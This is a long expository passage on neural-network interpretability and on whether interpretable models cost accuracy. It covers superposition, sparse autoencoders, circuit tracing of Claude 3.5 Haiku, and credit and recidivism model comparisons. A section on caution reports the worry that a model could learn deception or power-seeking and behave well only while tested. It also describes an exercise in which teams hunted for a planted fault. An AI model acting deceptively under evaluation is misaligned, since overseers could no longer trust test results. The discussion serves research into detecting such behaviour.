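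People who argue that a network's workings can be discovered hope that a much shorter description exists alongside the recorded numbers, in terms that people recognise, and that it correctly predicts what the network will do when someone alters it. They don't think the numbers are an explanation in themselves.

A network may not have such a description, because nobody designed it to have one. *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an April 2025 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeats his co-founder Chris Olah's remark that these systems are "grown more than they are built". Engineers choose the conditions for training, but not the structure that results. The readable neurons of the family-tree network give some reason to hope that such descriptions exist, but researchers still needed a method that would work on any network.

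### One neuron at a time

The simplest method is to find out what activates a single neuron. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes what would justify calling a neuron a "blue" neuron. Its activation should be high wherever the word "blue" appears and close to zero elsewhere. Raising or lowering the activation by hand should also push the model's output towards or away from blue things. This second test is needed because a neuron could track the word without affecting the output.

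Early results were encouraging. In 2014 Zeiler and Fergus showed that the layers of an image network progress from detecting edges to detecting more complex patterns. Other researchers soon found neurons in text models that tracked quotation marks, brackets and line length. Amodei describes an image network in which researchers also worked out how the neurons connect. Its car detector combined signals from neurons that detect wheels below the car with other visual signals. If the pneumonia researchers had been able to read their network this way, they could have looked for asthma directly instead of inferring the problem from another model's rule.

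Language models proved harder. Anthropic's researchers found some neurons that represented single words or concepts, but Amodei calls the vast majority an "incoherent pastiche". A polysemantic neuron of this kind might respond to the word "blue", to legal citations and to Korean text. The label "blue" would then be wrong much of the time, and anyone who switched the neuron off to remove blue would disturb the other two as well. (Some researchers argued in late 2026 that neurons are less mixed than this.)

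### Three features in two neurons

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over many of them.

Suppose the two neurons can have positive or negative activations and must record whether a text is about dogs, Texas or music. Each feature gets a pair of activations: (1, 0) for dogs, (−0.5, 0.87) for Texas and (−0.5, −0.87) for music. On a graph, these pairs are three arrows of equal length, 120 degrees apart.

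To detect a feature, the next layer multiplies each activation by the matching number in that feature's pair, adds the two products, and sets a negative total to zero. For a text about Texas, the Texas total is (−0.5 × −0.5) + (0.87 × 0.87), or about 1. The dog total is (−0.5 × 1) + (0.87 × 0), or −0.5, and the music total is also about −0.5, so both become zero.

| Subject of the text | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Dog reading | Texas reading | Music reading |
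|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Texas | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Music | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Dogs and Texas | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The network can read all three features correctly, but a person who studied only neuron 1 could not tell Texas from music, because its activation is −0.5 for both.

The last two rows show that features interfere with one another when they occur together. When two are present, each reads at half strength, and when all three are, the activations are the same as for a text about none of them. The arrangement therefore works only if features are sparse, meaning that few are present at once. This is plausible for language, since most texts are not about dogs, Texas or music. A real layer has thousands of neurons, so it can hold a vast number of arrows that are nearly at right angles to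 one another and barely affect each other's readings. Amodei thinks that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts.

*Toy Models of Superposition*, published in September 2022 in Anthropic's online research series, *Transformer Circuits Thread*, studied superposition in networks small enough to understand fully. For large language models, Barez and colleagues still call superposition a hypothesis. They cite Lecomte and colleagues, who showed that polysemantic neurons can arise even when a network has enough neurons to give each feature its own. Superposition would produce polysemantic neurons, but finding them does not prove that superposition is the cause.

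### Unmixing the activations

If features are arrows of this kind, researchers need a way to find the arrows without knowing in advance what they stand for. To do this, they train a separate network, called a sparse autoencoder, on activations recorded from the model. The idea is older than language models. In the 1990s, Olshausen and Field broke photographs down into combinations of a few basic patterns, and the patterns resembled those that cells in the visual cortex respond to.

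The autoencoder has two parts. The encoder turns a list of activations, h, into a longer list of feature strengths, z. The decoder then uses z to rebuild the original activations as closely as it can:

z = max(0, W₁h + b)

ĥ = W₂z

W₁, W₂ and b are weights that training sets. Each column of W₂ is one arrow, and ĥ ("h-hat") is the rebuilt list. Training minimises this loss:

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × (sum of the feature strengths)

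The first part is the reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between the original and rebuilt activations. The second part is a penalty for using features, and λ sets its size. Without the penalty, the autoencoder could represent every text with a small amount of every feature, which would be accurate but useless to a reader.

Suppose the decoder has already learned the three arrows above, λ is 0.1, and the text is about dogs, so that h is (1, 0). The table compares four descriptions the encoder could give:

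| Strength of dogs, Texas, music | Rebuilt activations | Error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | (0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1.5, 0.5, 0.5 | (1, 0) | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1, 0, 0 | (1, 0) | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.95, 0, 0 | (0.95, 0) | 0.0025 | 0.095 | 0.0975 |

The second and third descriptions both rebuild the activations perfectly, but the one that mentions only dogs has a lower penalty. The last row has the lowest loss, even though it slightly understates a feature that is present. Researchers call this understatement shrinkage. Some newer designs avoid it by dropping the penalty and keeping only a fixed number of the strongest features, often 32. Researchers also have to fix the length of the arrows, because otherwise training could lower the penalty by halving every strength and doubling the length of every arrow.

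The features have no names at this stage, so researchers collect the passages that activate each one most strongly and work out what the passages have in common, or have a language model do it. Anthropic extracted features from a one-layer model in October 2023 and later, by Amodei's account, more than 30 million from Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized commercial model. One of these features stood for "genres of music that express discontent". When Anthropic's researchers artificially increased the activation of the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model kept bringing up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

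### Tracing a circuit

A list of features does not show how a model gets from a question to an answer. In March 2025 Anthropic published two papers on a method for finding this out. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then the company's lightweight commercial model.

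The researchers began by building a replacement model. A language model like Claude alternates between attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, and layers of neurons, which process the information at each position. The researchers trained a substitute for the neuron layers, with 30 million features in the version for Claude. The substitute takes a layer's input and produces the layer's output using features instead of neurons, whereas a sparse autoencoder only copies a set of activations. Each feature takes its input at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one.

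The substitute does not match Claude's results exactly, so for each prompt the researchers add corrections, called "error nodes", that make up the difference. They also copy Claude's attention patterns for that prompt and hold them fixed. The adjusted model then gives exactly the same output as Claude on that prompt, with as much of the calculation as possible expressed in features.

An attribution graph is a map of this calculation. Its nodes are the pieces of the prompt, the active features, the error nodes and the possible outputs. The strength of a connection is the activation of its source node multiplied by the weight between the two nodes. Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. If a "Texas" feature has an activation of 2 and its weight to a "say Austin" feature is 0.6, it contributes 1.2 to that feature. The sum of all these contributions determines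 how active "say Austin" becomes.

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of connections. Ameisen and colleagues remove the least influential ones, which typically cuts the number of nodes to a tenth and loses about 20% of the behaviour the graph explains. Hundreds of nodes can remain, and the researchers group related ones by hand.

The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude. To test it, Lindsey and colleagues changed the activations inside Claude itself. When they suppressed the "Texas" features in the Dallas example and activated "California" features found with a similar prompt about Oakland, Claude answered "Sacramento".

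### How Claude 3.5 Haiku found a rhyme

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and Claude finished it with a line ending in "starving rabbit". It might have written word by word and picked a rhyme only at the end, or it might have chosen "rabbit" first and written a line that led there. Anthropic had guessed that Claude wrote word by word without much forethought.

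In the attribution graph, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. Features for the sound at the end of "grab it" had activated them. The "rabbit" features then contributed to the final word. They also contributed to the word "like" in the middle of the line, through features that are active before comparisons.

When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, Claude wrote a different line that ended naturally in "habit". When they suppressed both words and activated a feature for "green" from another poem, "green" became a likely ending. The same changes had no effect at any other position. In a random sample of 25 poems, Claude ended its line with the injected word ("rabbit" or "green") in 70% of cases. For example, a line in a poem about moonlight came to mention a meadow's "verdant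 green", while one attempt to inject "rabbit" produced a line about a timid hare.

The suppression experiment is the better evidence of planning because it removes something Claude was using. The injections show only that Claude can write towards a word someone else has chosen. The researchers found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined. For the other half, they could not tell whether Claude had not planned ahead or the replacement model lacked features for the words Claude had planned.

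Still, black-box testing could not have shown this so directly, because both ways of writing could produce the same couplet, just as Ashby's wheel and circuit gave the same readings. The researchers could tell the two ways apart by changing one step inside the network.

The rhyme example is also one of the successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They call their published examples a biased sample and say that even these capture only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

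### Features in a network that has learned nothing

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a method for discovering what networks have learned should find nothing interesting in it. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They replaced the weights with random numbers that had the same average and spread as the originals, then trained sparse autoencoders on both the trained and randomized models and compared the features the autoencoders found.

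A language model wrote a description of each feature from passages that activated it. The researchers then marked words in other passages, and a language model used the description to judge which of the marked words activated the feature. They scored the answers by AUC. For the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. In a control, the researchers replaced each word fed to the trained model with new random noise every time the word appeared, and the scores were close to 0.5.

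The likely reason is that the text itself has structure. A random network scrambles its input, but it scrambles the word "Texas" fairly consistently, so an autoencoder can find a feature that responds to "Texas". A description of that feature would be accurate, but it would describe the text rather than anything the network had learned to do. A high score for readable features is therefore poor evidence that researchers have discovered how a model works.

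Heap and colleagues did find a difference when they measured how many different words activated each feature. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, while features in the random models responded to only one or a few words at every depth. Earlier studies had also distinguished trained networks from random ones. Bricken and colleagues did so with the same sort of score on a one-layer model, and Karvonen and colleagues found much more meaningful structure in trained chess-playing networks than in random ones. Heap and colleagues accept that some features of trained models clearly reflect learned computation, and they recommend that researchers routinely compare trained models with random ones.

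The objection is weaker against the rhyme result, where the evidence is a change in Claude's output rather than how readable the features look. When Lindsey and colleagues changed the features, Claude wrote a different line. A random network cannot write a couplet, so it has nothing comparable to change.

Differences between training runs weaken the idea that autoencoders reveal a network's true parts. Barez and colleagues report that when researchers train the same autoencoder twice on the same data from different random starting points, often fewer than half of the features are the same. Common and clear features tend to survive, while rare ones vary. Features can also have gaps. A feature for words that start with S may not activate on "short" because a separate feature for "short" has taken over that case, so anyone using the first feature to detect S words would miss some. Barez and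 colleagues advise researchers to present their features as one workable way of dividing up the activations, since others may be equally good.

This matters less for some purposes than others. A driver can cross a city using either of two maps that divide it into different districts. But an auditor who searches a list of features for a dangerous one needs to know that the list would include it, and rare features are the most likely to be missing.

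### What the replacement model leaves out

The replacement model is fairly inaccurate when it runs without corrections. Ameisen and colleagues tested replacements for a small 18-layer language model, using prompts that the original had completed correctly but without great confidence. The best replacement chose the same next fragment of text as the original 50% of the time. Adding error nodes makes the replacement match the original on any single prompt, but nobody can interpret those nodes, so the explanation still omits whatever the features missed.

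The method also doesn't explain attention. A graph can show that information moved from one word to another, but not why. Lindsey and colleagues encountered this limit when they traced how Claude finds the opposite of "small" in French. A crucial link between the features for "opposite" and "large" seemed to work by changing where attention went, and the graph could not show it.

The corrected replacement could also match Claude's output on a prompt through a different computation, as Rudin worries any imitation could. Interventions are the main safeguard, but some are more informative than others. The researchers' technique holds activations fixed up to a chosen layer, which guarantees that some effects inside the model will agree with the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in what Claude writes.

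For anyone who wants to know whether a model is safe, the incompleteness is the most serious limitation. Lindsey and colleagues warn of a "very significant likelihood" that their method would miss the computation that mattered. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model contains some dangerous behaviour, and that an inspection would find it one time in four and never raises a false alarm. A clean result lowers the chance only to 7.7%. If the inspection found such behaviour 95 times in 100, a clean result would lower the chance to about 0.6%. (These figures are invented. The quarter of prompts on which the graphs were satisfying is not a detection rate, and nobody has measured one.)

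The researchers reply that they offered the method as a stepping stone, not as a finished way to inspect a network. They expect to replace its main component, and they regard their examples as proof that particular mechanisms exist in particular cases. They also argue that the method can reveal things nobody thought to look for. A researcher who already suspects that Claude plans its rhymes can test the idea with simpler tools, but Anthropic's researchers had suspected that it didn't. When a graph is readable, they say, a practised person can often spot the main mechanisms within ten minutes and get the overall picture in an hour or two.

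Outsiders can now check some of this work. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software for drawing attribution graphs of models with published weights. *Circuit-Tracer* (2025) describes a library for the same purpose and reports tests on models with up to 14 billion weights, while Kimi K3 has 200 times as many.

Amodei also describes a practical trial in which one team at Anthropic planted a fault in a model and several other teams had to find it. More than one succeeded, and some of those used interpretability tools productively. This shows that the tools can help people who already know a model has a fault, but a company about to release a model does not know whether it has one.

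### Ignorance as a reason for caution

Those who think a network's workings can be discovered have a distinctive argument for caution. They reason that people cannot rule out dangerous behaviour in a model they do not understand, that the most capable models could do great harm, and that research could supply the missing understanding. They conclude that developers should limit what they release, and speed up the research, until they can see how the models work. The argument depends heavily on the last premise, because waiting would gain nothing if large models were opaque by nature, as Chesterman says some systems are.

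Amodei made a version of this argument in April 2025. He worried in particular that training might produce a tendency to deceive people or to seek power. Testers would have trouble finding it, because a deceptive model might behave well in the test. He compared this to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. He expected that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, and considered it "basically unacceptable" for people to be totally ignorant of how they work.

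The argument has since reached a wider scientific audience. *When the Creation Becomes Opaque* (Pettersen, 2026) describes an editorial in *Science* in which Eric Horvitz and Robert West warned that the period in which people can still keep AI intelligible is ending. Without a sustained effort, they wrote, people may come to depend on systems they can "neither adequately understand nor effectively guide". They were also concerned that a system people use every day may learn which fears and needs drive its users' preferences while those users understand less and less about the system.

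Good trial results are weaker evidence about how a model will behave afterwards if the model might act differently during a trial. This limits how far London's medical examples count against the case for studying a network's internals. Doctors prescribed lithium for decades without knowing how it worked, but lithium does not act differently when someone is running a trial. The difference matters only for models that are capable of something like deception. There is no reason to suspect that a network that scores loan applications or traces objects in microscope images behaves well only because it is being tested. Testing such a network is much closer to testing a drug, so ignorance of its internals is a weaker reason not to use it.

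Opacity also makes the danger hard to establish. Amodei conceded that, when he wrote, nobody had solid evidence of deception or power-seeking in truly real-world conditions, and he thought this was partly because nobody could look inside a model and see it happening. A sceptic can fairly answer that a reason for missing evidence is not evidence of danger. The case for caution has to rest on how bad the harm would be and how little the available tests can rule out.

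Amodei's proposals are milder than one might expect from his argument. He asked companies and universities to assign more people to interpretability research, and governments to make developers disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability before a release. He opposed making inspections of models' internals compulsory at that stage, because the methods were too immature for a law to specify. He also wanted limits on exports of advanced chips to China, so that democratic countries could build up a lead and use part of it to understand their models. Some of this suits Anthropic, which Amodei openly said planned to sell interpretability to industries where explanations are valuable. This commercial interest is a reason to examine the proposals carefully, but it does not make his argument wrong.

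Timing is a bigger difficulty. Amodei was confident that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced models within five to ten years, and Anthropic aimed to detect most problems reliably by 2027. If the methods took five years to become reliable and the powerful systems arrived in 2027, the gap would be about three years. Amodei hoped that export controls would provide a lead of one or two years.

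## Does an interpretable model cost accuracy?

People who defend black box models usually argue that these models predict better than interpretable ones. Breiman held that accuracy generally requires complicated methods, and he called the conflict between accuracy and simplicity the "Occam dilemma". If he was right, a hospital that insists on an interpretable model can expect more wrong predictions.

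Breiman also noted in his essay that very different models often predict the same data about equally well. He named this the Rashomon effect, after a Japanese film in which four characters give conflicting accounts of the same crime, and used it to criticize statisticians who read one model's weights as facts about nature. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, argues that the effect also resolves the Occam dilemma, because if a great many models are equally good, some of them are probably simple.

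### When a simple model is among the good ones

Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the set of equally good models, or Rashomon set, as follows:

R(F, θ) = all models f in F for which L(f) ≤ L(f*) + θ

F is the class of models under consideration, such as all decision trees up to a certain depth. L(f) is a model's loss on the training data, for example the share of cases it gets wrong, and f* is the model in F with the lowest loss. The margin θ is the extra loss someone is willing to accept. If the best tree gets 27% of cases wrong and θ is 0.01, the set contains every tree that gets at most 28% wrong.

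To show why the size of the set matters, Semenova and colleagues imagine a class of 100,000 models and pick the "simple" ones at random. If 1% of the class is in the set, the chance that none of 526 picks is in it is 0.99⁵²⁶, or about 0.5%. If only 0.1% is in the set, it takes about 5,156 picks to get similar odds.

Real simple models, however, are not a random sample. All the scorecards might be in the same part of F, where every model is poor. The paper's main theorem requires that every good complicated model have a simple model within some small distance δ of it, and that models close to each other have similar losses. If the set is also wide enough to include those simple neighbours, it contains at least one simple model for each well-separated region, so a larger set contains more simple models.

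The argument depends mostly on the requirement about neighbours. If every good model has a simple neighbour, then the best model has one too, and the only remaining doubt is whether that neighbour's loss falls within the margin. Semenova and colleagues concede that most of their conditions are hard to verify in practice. As a rough check, they suggest training several standard methods on the data. If all do about equally well, the set may be large, and it is worth searching for a simple model.

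Whether two models count as equally accurate also depends on the margin of difference allowed. One percentage point means 10,000 more wrong predictions on a million loans, so a lender might reasonably reject a margin that a researcher would accept.

### Why noisy outcomes favour simple models

Noise is the part of an outcome that the inputs cannot explain. Two borrowers may have identical records, but one repays and the other loses their job and defaults. No model can predict both outcomes correctly from those records.

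Noise in the outcomes shrinks the differences in accuracy between models. If a model would be wrong about a share e of cases without noise, and chance then reverses a share ρ of the outcomes, the model's error becomes ρ + (1 − 2ρ)e. Suppose two models would have errors of 5% and 15% without noise, a difference of ten points. If chance reverses 30% of outcomes, their errors become 32% and 36%, a difference of four points.

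In *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) describe another effect of noise, on the analyst's choice of model. Noise makes it easier for a complicated model to memorise accidents in the training data, so the model does worse on new data. The analyst notices and switches to a simpler class of models, a larger share of which are good. The researchers measured that share on 19 datasets and found that it fell as they allowed deeper trees or more inputs. When they randomly reversed up to a quarter of the outcomes in 12 datasets, the number of good trees rose on average. They acknowledge that the link between noise and the size of the set of good models rests mostly on experiments like these rather than on tight mathematical bounds.

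If outcomes follow exactly from a complicated rule, the set of accurate models can be tiny. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) point out in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* that this is why a simple imitation of a black box usually loses accuracy. The black box's outputs contain no noise, so the imitation has to reproduce a complicated rule exactly, while a simple model trained on the real, noisy outcomes does not.

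Rudin came to this view through practical work. From 2007 she worked on predicting manhole fires and explosions in New York, using dispatchers' trouble tickets and electrical records going back to the 1880s. No complicated method improved on logistic regression. Power engineers could also understand the regression, and their comments helped her team correct the data, which improved the predictions.

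Rudin thinks Breiman saw a trade-off because his simple models were too simple. They were mainly weighted sums and the trees produced by CART, a program he had helped create in 1984. CART chooses one branch at a time by rules of thumb, whereas newer programs search for the best whole tree. The B that Breiman gave trees for prediction therefore applied only to CART's trees. Hoadley had told Breiman that his large scorecard slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 weights. Rudin sees this result as the norm, although Breiman considered it an exception.

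### The 2018 credit challenge

In 2018 FICO, Hoadley's former employer, publicly released data on about 10,000 applications for credit secured on a home. The data included 23 inputs for each applicant and a record of whether the applicant fell at least 90 days behind on payments within two years. FICO asked researchers for models both accurate and explainable. According to Rudin and colleagues, the organisers wanted explanations of black boxes because they did not believe an accurate interpretable model existed.

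*A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes an interpretable model built by a Duke University team that included Rudin. The model sorts its inputs into ten groups, such as the length of the applicant's credit history. It adds up points within each group to produce a probability of default, then combines the ten probabilities. The researchers also constrained the model to match common sense. For example, it can never treat a longer credit history as a greater risk.

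They divided the data into ten parts, trained each model on nine of them and tested it on the tenth, then repeated this until every part had served as the test. The table shows the averages for some of the models, with the original inputs and with inputs that the researchers had cut into ranges:

| Model | AUC, original inputs | AUC, inputs in ranges | Accuracy, inputs in ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
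| Duke's two-layer model | Not applicable | 0.806 | 73.8% |
| Logistic regression | 0.771 | 0.801 | 73.1% |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 0.782 | 0.800 | 73.2% |
| Eight-layer neural network | 0.750 | 0.792 | 72.2% |
| Random forest | 0.744 | 0.757 | 69.7% |

Dividing the inputs into ranges raised every model's AUC, and it helped logistic regression more than switching to XGBoost did. The black boxes showed no advantage. The Duke model beat XGBoost by 0.006, but that lead is too small to mean much because each model's AUC typically varied by about 0.025 between tests.

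Even simpler models came close. Rudin and colleagues report a decision tree with seven endpoints that a program found in eight seconds and that was right about 72% of the time. *Consumer-Driven Explanations for Machine Learning Decisions* (2020) reports 71% for just two rules, learned with an IBM method from Dash, Günlük and Wei's *Boolean Decision Rules via Column Generation* (2018). Rules this short give only a yes or a no, so they cannot rank the applicants they refuse, and a lender that charges riskier borrowers more needs that ranking. Accuracy does not measure how well a model ranks applicants. AUC does, and the IBM method scored only 0.621 on it in Chen and colleagues' test.

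An IBM team won the challenge, and NYU Tandon's *Summer Undergraduate Research Students Score Big in the FICO Challenge* reports that its students came second. The Duke team received a separate award. The placings are weak evidence of accuracy, because FICO scored the winner on how useful its explanations were to a data scientist and how long they took to read.

The Duke researchers were testing their own model, and Efron had warned that new methods look good partly because their inventors put more effort into them. Extra effort cannot fully explain the result here, since ordinary logistic regression did just as well as XGBoost.

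The choice of applicants is a more serious limitation. They had already been screened for a high risk of default, and about half did default. Rudin and colleagues treat success on such difficult data as a promising sign for other problems, but their own theory suggests that simple models should do best when outcomes are hard to predict. A lender's full range of applicants could contain patterns that only a more complicated model would pick up.

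Models that predict equally well can also rely on different inputs. One of the 23 inputs is an "external risk estimate", which combines other signs of risk into a single number. Scrambling it raised the boosted trees' loss by 18%, but the Duke model's by only 1%. Two banks with equally accurate models could therefore refuse different people. Even a readable model that uses such an estimate doesn't show how the estimate was calculated, because another formula produced it.

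### COMPAS against two inputs

Researchers have made similar comparisons with COMPAS. According to *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*, COMPAS draws on 137 questions, including whether a defendant's parents ever went to jail and how many of the defendant's friends take illegal drugs. Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, found that a weighted sum of two inputs predicted nearly as well as COMPAS. Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?* identifies them as age and number of previous convictions.

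Dressel and Farid also found that people with little or no expertise in criminal justice predicted recidivism as accurately as COMPAS. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* largely replicated this result. Its participants were right 64% of the time and COMPAS 65%, while the researchers' own logistic regression reached 68%. In *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017), short lists of rules from the CORELS program averaged 66.5% accuracy over ten tests, compared with 66.0% for COMPAS.

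These figures are good evidence against paying for COMPAS, but weaker evidence about whether complexity improves accuracy, because COMPAS itself is probably simple. They show that courts gained very little accuracy from its secrecy and long questionnaire. *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning for Criminal Recidivism* (2020) addresses complexity more directly by comparing black boxes with interpretable models, both trained on records from Florida and Kentucky. Several of the interpretable models predicted as well as the black boxes.

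Rudin co-wrote that paper, the CORELS paper and the account of the Duke model, so much of this evidence comes from one research group. But Dressel and Farid worked independently of that group, as did the pneumonia researchers whose if-then rules were nearly as accurate as a neural network.

### Tables of data in 2026

Interpretable models still do well on tables, where each row is a case and each column is an input with a known meaning. In *Rethinking GA2Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) tested a new additive model, which adds up curves much as Caruana's pneumonia model does. It ranked in the top third of about 30 methods on a large collection of prediction tasks. The researchers also report that its additive structure was an advantage when the test cases differed from the training cases, where many models fail.

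It is hard to know beforehand which interpretable method will work. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) compares 16 of them on 216 datasets. Additive models and programs that search for a short formula were generally best at predicting quantities, such as prices, but no method was consistently best at predicting categories, such as whether a borrower will default. A hospital that gets a poor result from one interpretable method and concludes that it needs a black box may have picked the wrong method.

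Some accurate additive models are also harder to read than their form suggests. Koike (2026) argues in *BAM* that the graphs they learn for pairs of inputs are often so jagged that nobody can check them against expert knowledge. Koike's alternative restricts each of these graphs to one smooth hill. On six datasets, it predicted about as well as standard additive models and came close to more flexible ones. A stricter standard of readability therefore seems to reduce accuracy only slightly.

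Pretrained models are a bigger challenge to Rudin's position. A conventional program learns from one table at a time, but a model such as TabPFN learns in advance from a huge number of artificial tables and can then fill in the outcomes missing from some rows of a user's table. TabPFN is the same general type of neural network as a language model, and *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026) describes its workings as opaque.

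Tabular foundation models now beat boosted trees, which had long been among the best methods for tables. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), TabPFN averaged 0.854 across 49 datasets, on a scale where 1 is perfect, and the boosted-tree program XGBoost averaged 0.828. In *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026), a newer version, TabPFN-3, had a higher AUC than CatBoost, another boosted-tree program, on 13 of 14 loan-default datasets.

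Rudin wrote in 2025 that complicated neural networks "haven't made a dent" in noisy problems, including loan default, and could not. The credit results count against that claim. They do not refute the argument from many good models, because the set of good models is defined relative to the best model in the class. If someone finds a better model, the cutoff moves, and scorecards that used to be inside the set can end up outside.

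The comparisons with XGBoost and CatBoost do not measure the gap between TabPFN and the best interpretable models. If the best interpretable models roughly equal boosted trees, as they did on the FICO data, the average gap is probably two or three points out of 100. The gap may be smaller where outcomes are very noisy. The 13 wins on credit data show that TabPFN-3's lead is consistent, not that it is large. Part of the lead may come from what TabPFN learned from other tables, which a scorecard fitted to one bank's records lacks. A bank could try to transfer some of that knowledge to an additive model by training it on TabPFN's predictions.

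### Why images, language and code are different

The evidence from tabular data does not carry over to photographs or text. Rudin distinguishes noisy problems from those in which the input settles the answer. A borrower's record does not settle whether the borrower will default, but a photograph does settle whether it contains a chair. With so little noise, a model can be improved until it is almost always right, and randomness does not explain a weaker model's errors.

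The inputs also work differently, since a missed payment means something by itself but a single pixel means almost nothing without many others. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models lose accuracy when outcomes depend mainly on large combinations of inputs. Suppose an outcome occurs exactly when an odd number of three switches are on, and every setting of the switches is equally common. Knowing one or two switches doesn't help predict the outcome, so an additive model that combines curves for single inputs with terms for pairs of inputs can only guess. A decision tree with eight endpoints gets every case right, but with 20 switches it would need more than a million endpoints.

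Rudin maintains in slides on the Philadelphia Fed's website that interpretable networks for computer vision can be as accurate as black boxes. But the networks she recommends, which compare pictures, still rely on an ordinary network to calculate the similarities, so a person cannot see why the model rated, say, two birds' heads as similar.

Researchers who want interpretable language models usually try to give the internal parts of a large network recognisable meanings. One design, the concept bottleneck, makes a model predict concepts that people have named and then base its answer on those concepts alone. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, finds that such models typically do worse than black boxes on large, complex tasks.

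In small experiments, language models designed to be interpretable have predicted text less well than ordinary ones. In *The Dual-Stream Transformer*, Kerce and Fox (2026) built a language model with 29 million weights and separated parts of its computation that are normally mixed together. Its loss in predicting text was 8% higher than that of an ordinary design when the parts were completely separate, and 2.5% higher when they had limited communication. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (2026) reports a "modest interpretability tax" at the scale of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019.

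A larger model, Steerling-8B, followed in August 2026. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) compares it with ordinary models of similar size that were trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. It scored within about 10% of them on average, and higher than models trained with similar computing power. This suggests that the design reduces accuracy only slightly at that size. But Steerling-8B answered only 44% of questions correctly on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems that leading models could answer almost perfectly by 2024, and 8% on a harder mathematics test. None of the seven tests in the comparison involved writing code.

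In *The Standard Interpretable Model*, Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026) go further and call the trade-off an artefact of how people design models. They report language models that match equivalent opaque ones without giving up any interpretability. This result and the survey's more pessimistic finding could both be right if interpretability reduces accuracy mainly on harder tasks or in larger models. Matching an opaque model of the same size is also much easier than matching the best model available. Nobody has yet shown what an interpretable design would achieve with the computing power that companies use for their leading models.

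"Interpretable" also means less for Steerling-8B than it does for a scorecard. A person doing one multiplication per second would need about 250 years to work through its 8 billion weights, so it fails Lipton's strictest test almost as badly as Kimi K3 does. At best, a reader can recognise the concepts Steerling-8B uses. The reported drop in performance of 10% or less is therefore for a model with labelled parts, and a language model that a person could follow from beginning to end might lose far more.

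Rudin and colleagues would make interpretable models the default for many high-stakes decisions, except where nobody has a practical way to build one. General-purpose systems like ChatGPT currently fall under that exception, but a bank's use of ChatGPT to score loan applicants would not, because a scorecard can do that job.

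## Do explanations given afterwards describe what the model did?

When no interpretable model can do the job, anyone who wants to understand a system has to explain the model it already uses. Regulators and customers often have to do the same even when an interpretable model would work, because someone else chose the model and they can only query it.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) points out that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself. People cannot read a complex model, so the paper proposes explaining it with a simpler model that approximates it.

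Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, give a practical reason for explaining a model's predictions afterwards. In one real dataset, patients' ID numbers happened to correlate strongly with their diagnoses. A model that relied on ID numbers would do well on test data from the same records and fail on new patients. Its predictions alone would not reveal the fault, but a doctor who saw "patient ID" in a list of reasons for a prediction would notice it immediately. A method that produces such lists for any model also lets engineers compare several models before choosing one.

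The list helps only if it is faithful, meaning that it describes the computation that produced the output. If it is not, a doctor who sees sensible symptoms on the list may trust a model that did not use them.

### Turning a network into rules

In the 1990s, researchers mostly tried to explain neural networks by extracting if-then rules from them. Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995), in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules from trained artificial neural networks*, warned that networks might not realise their full potential without some ability to explain themselves. Their scheme for classifying the methods became the standard one. El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023), in *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks*, list its five dimensions:

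- the form of the rules
- whether the method looks inside the network
- whether it needs a special kind of network or training
- the quality of the rules
- how much computation the method takes

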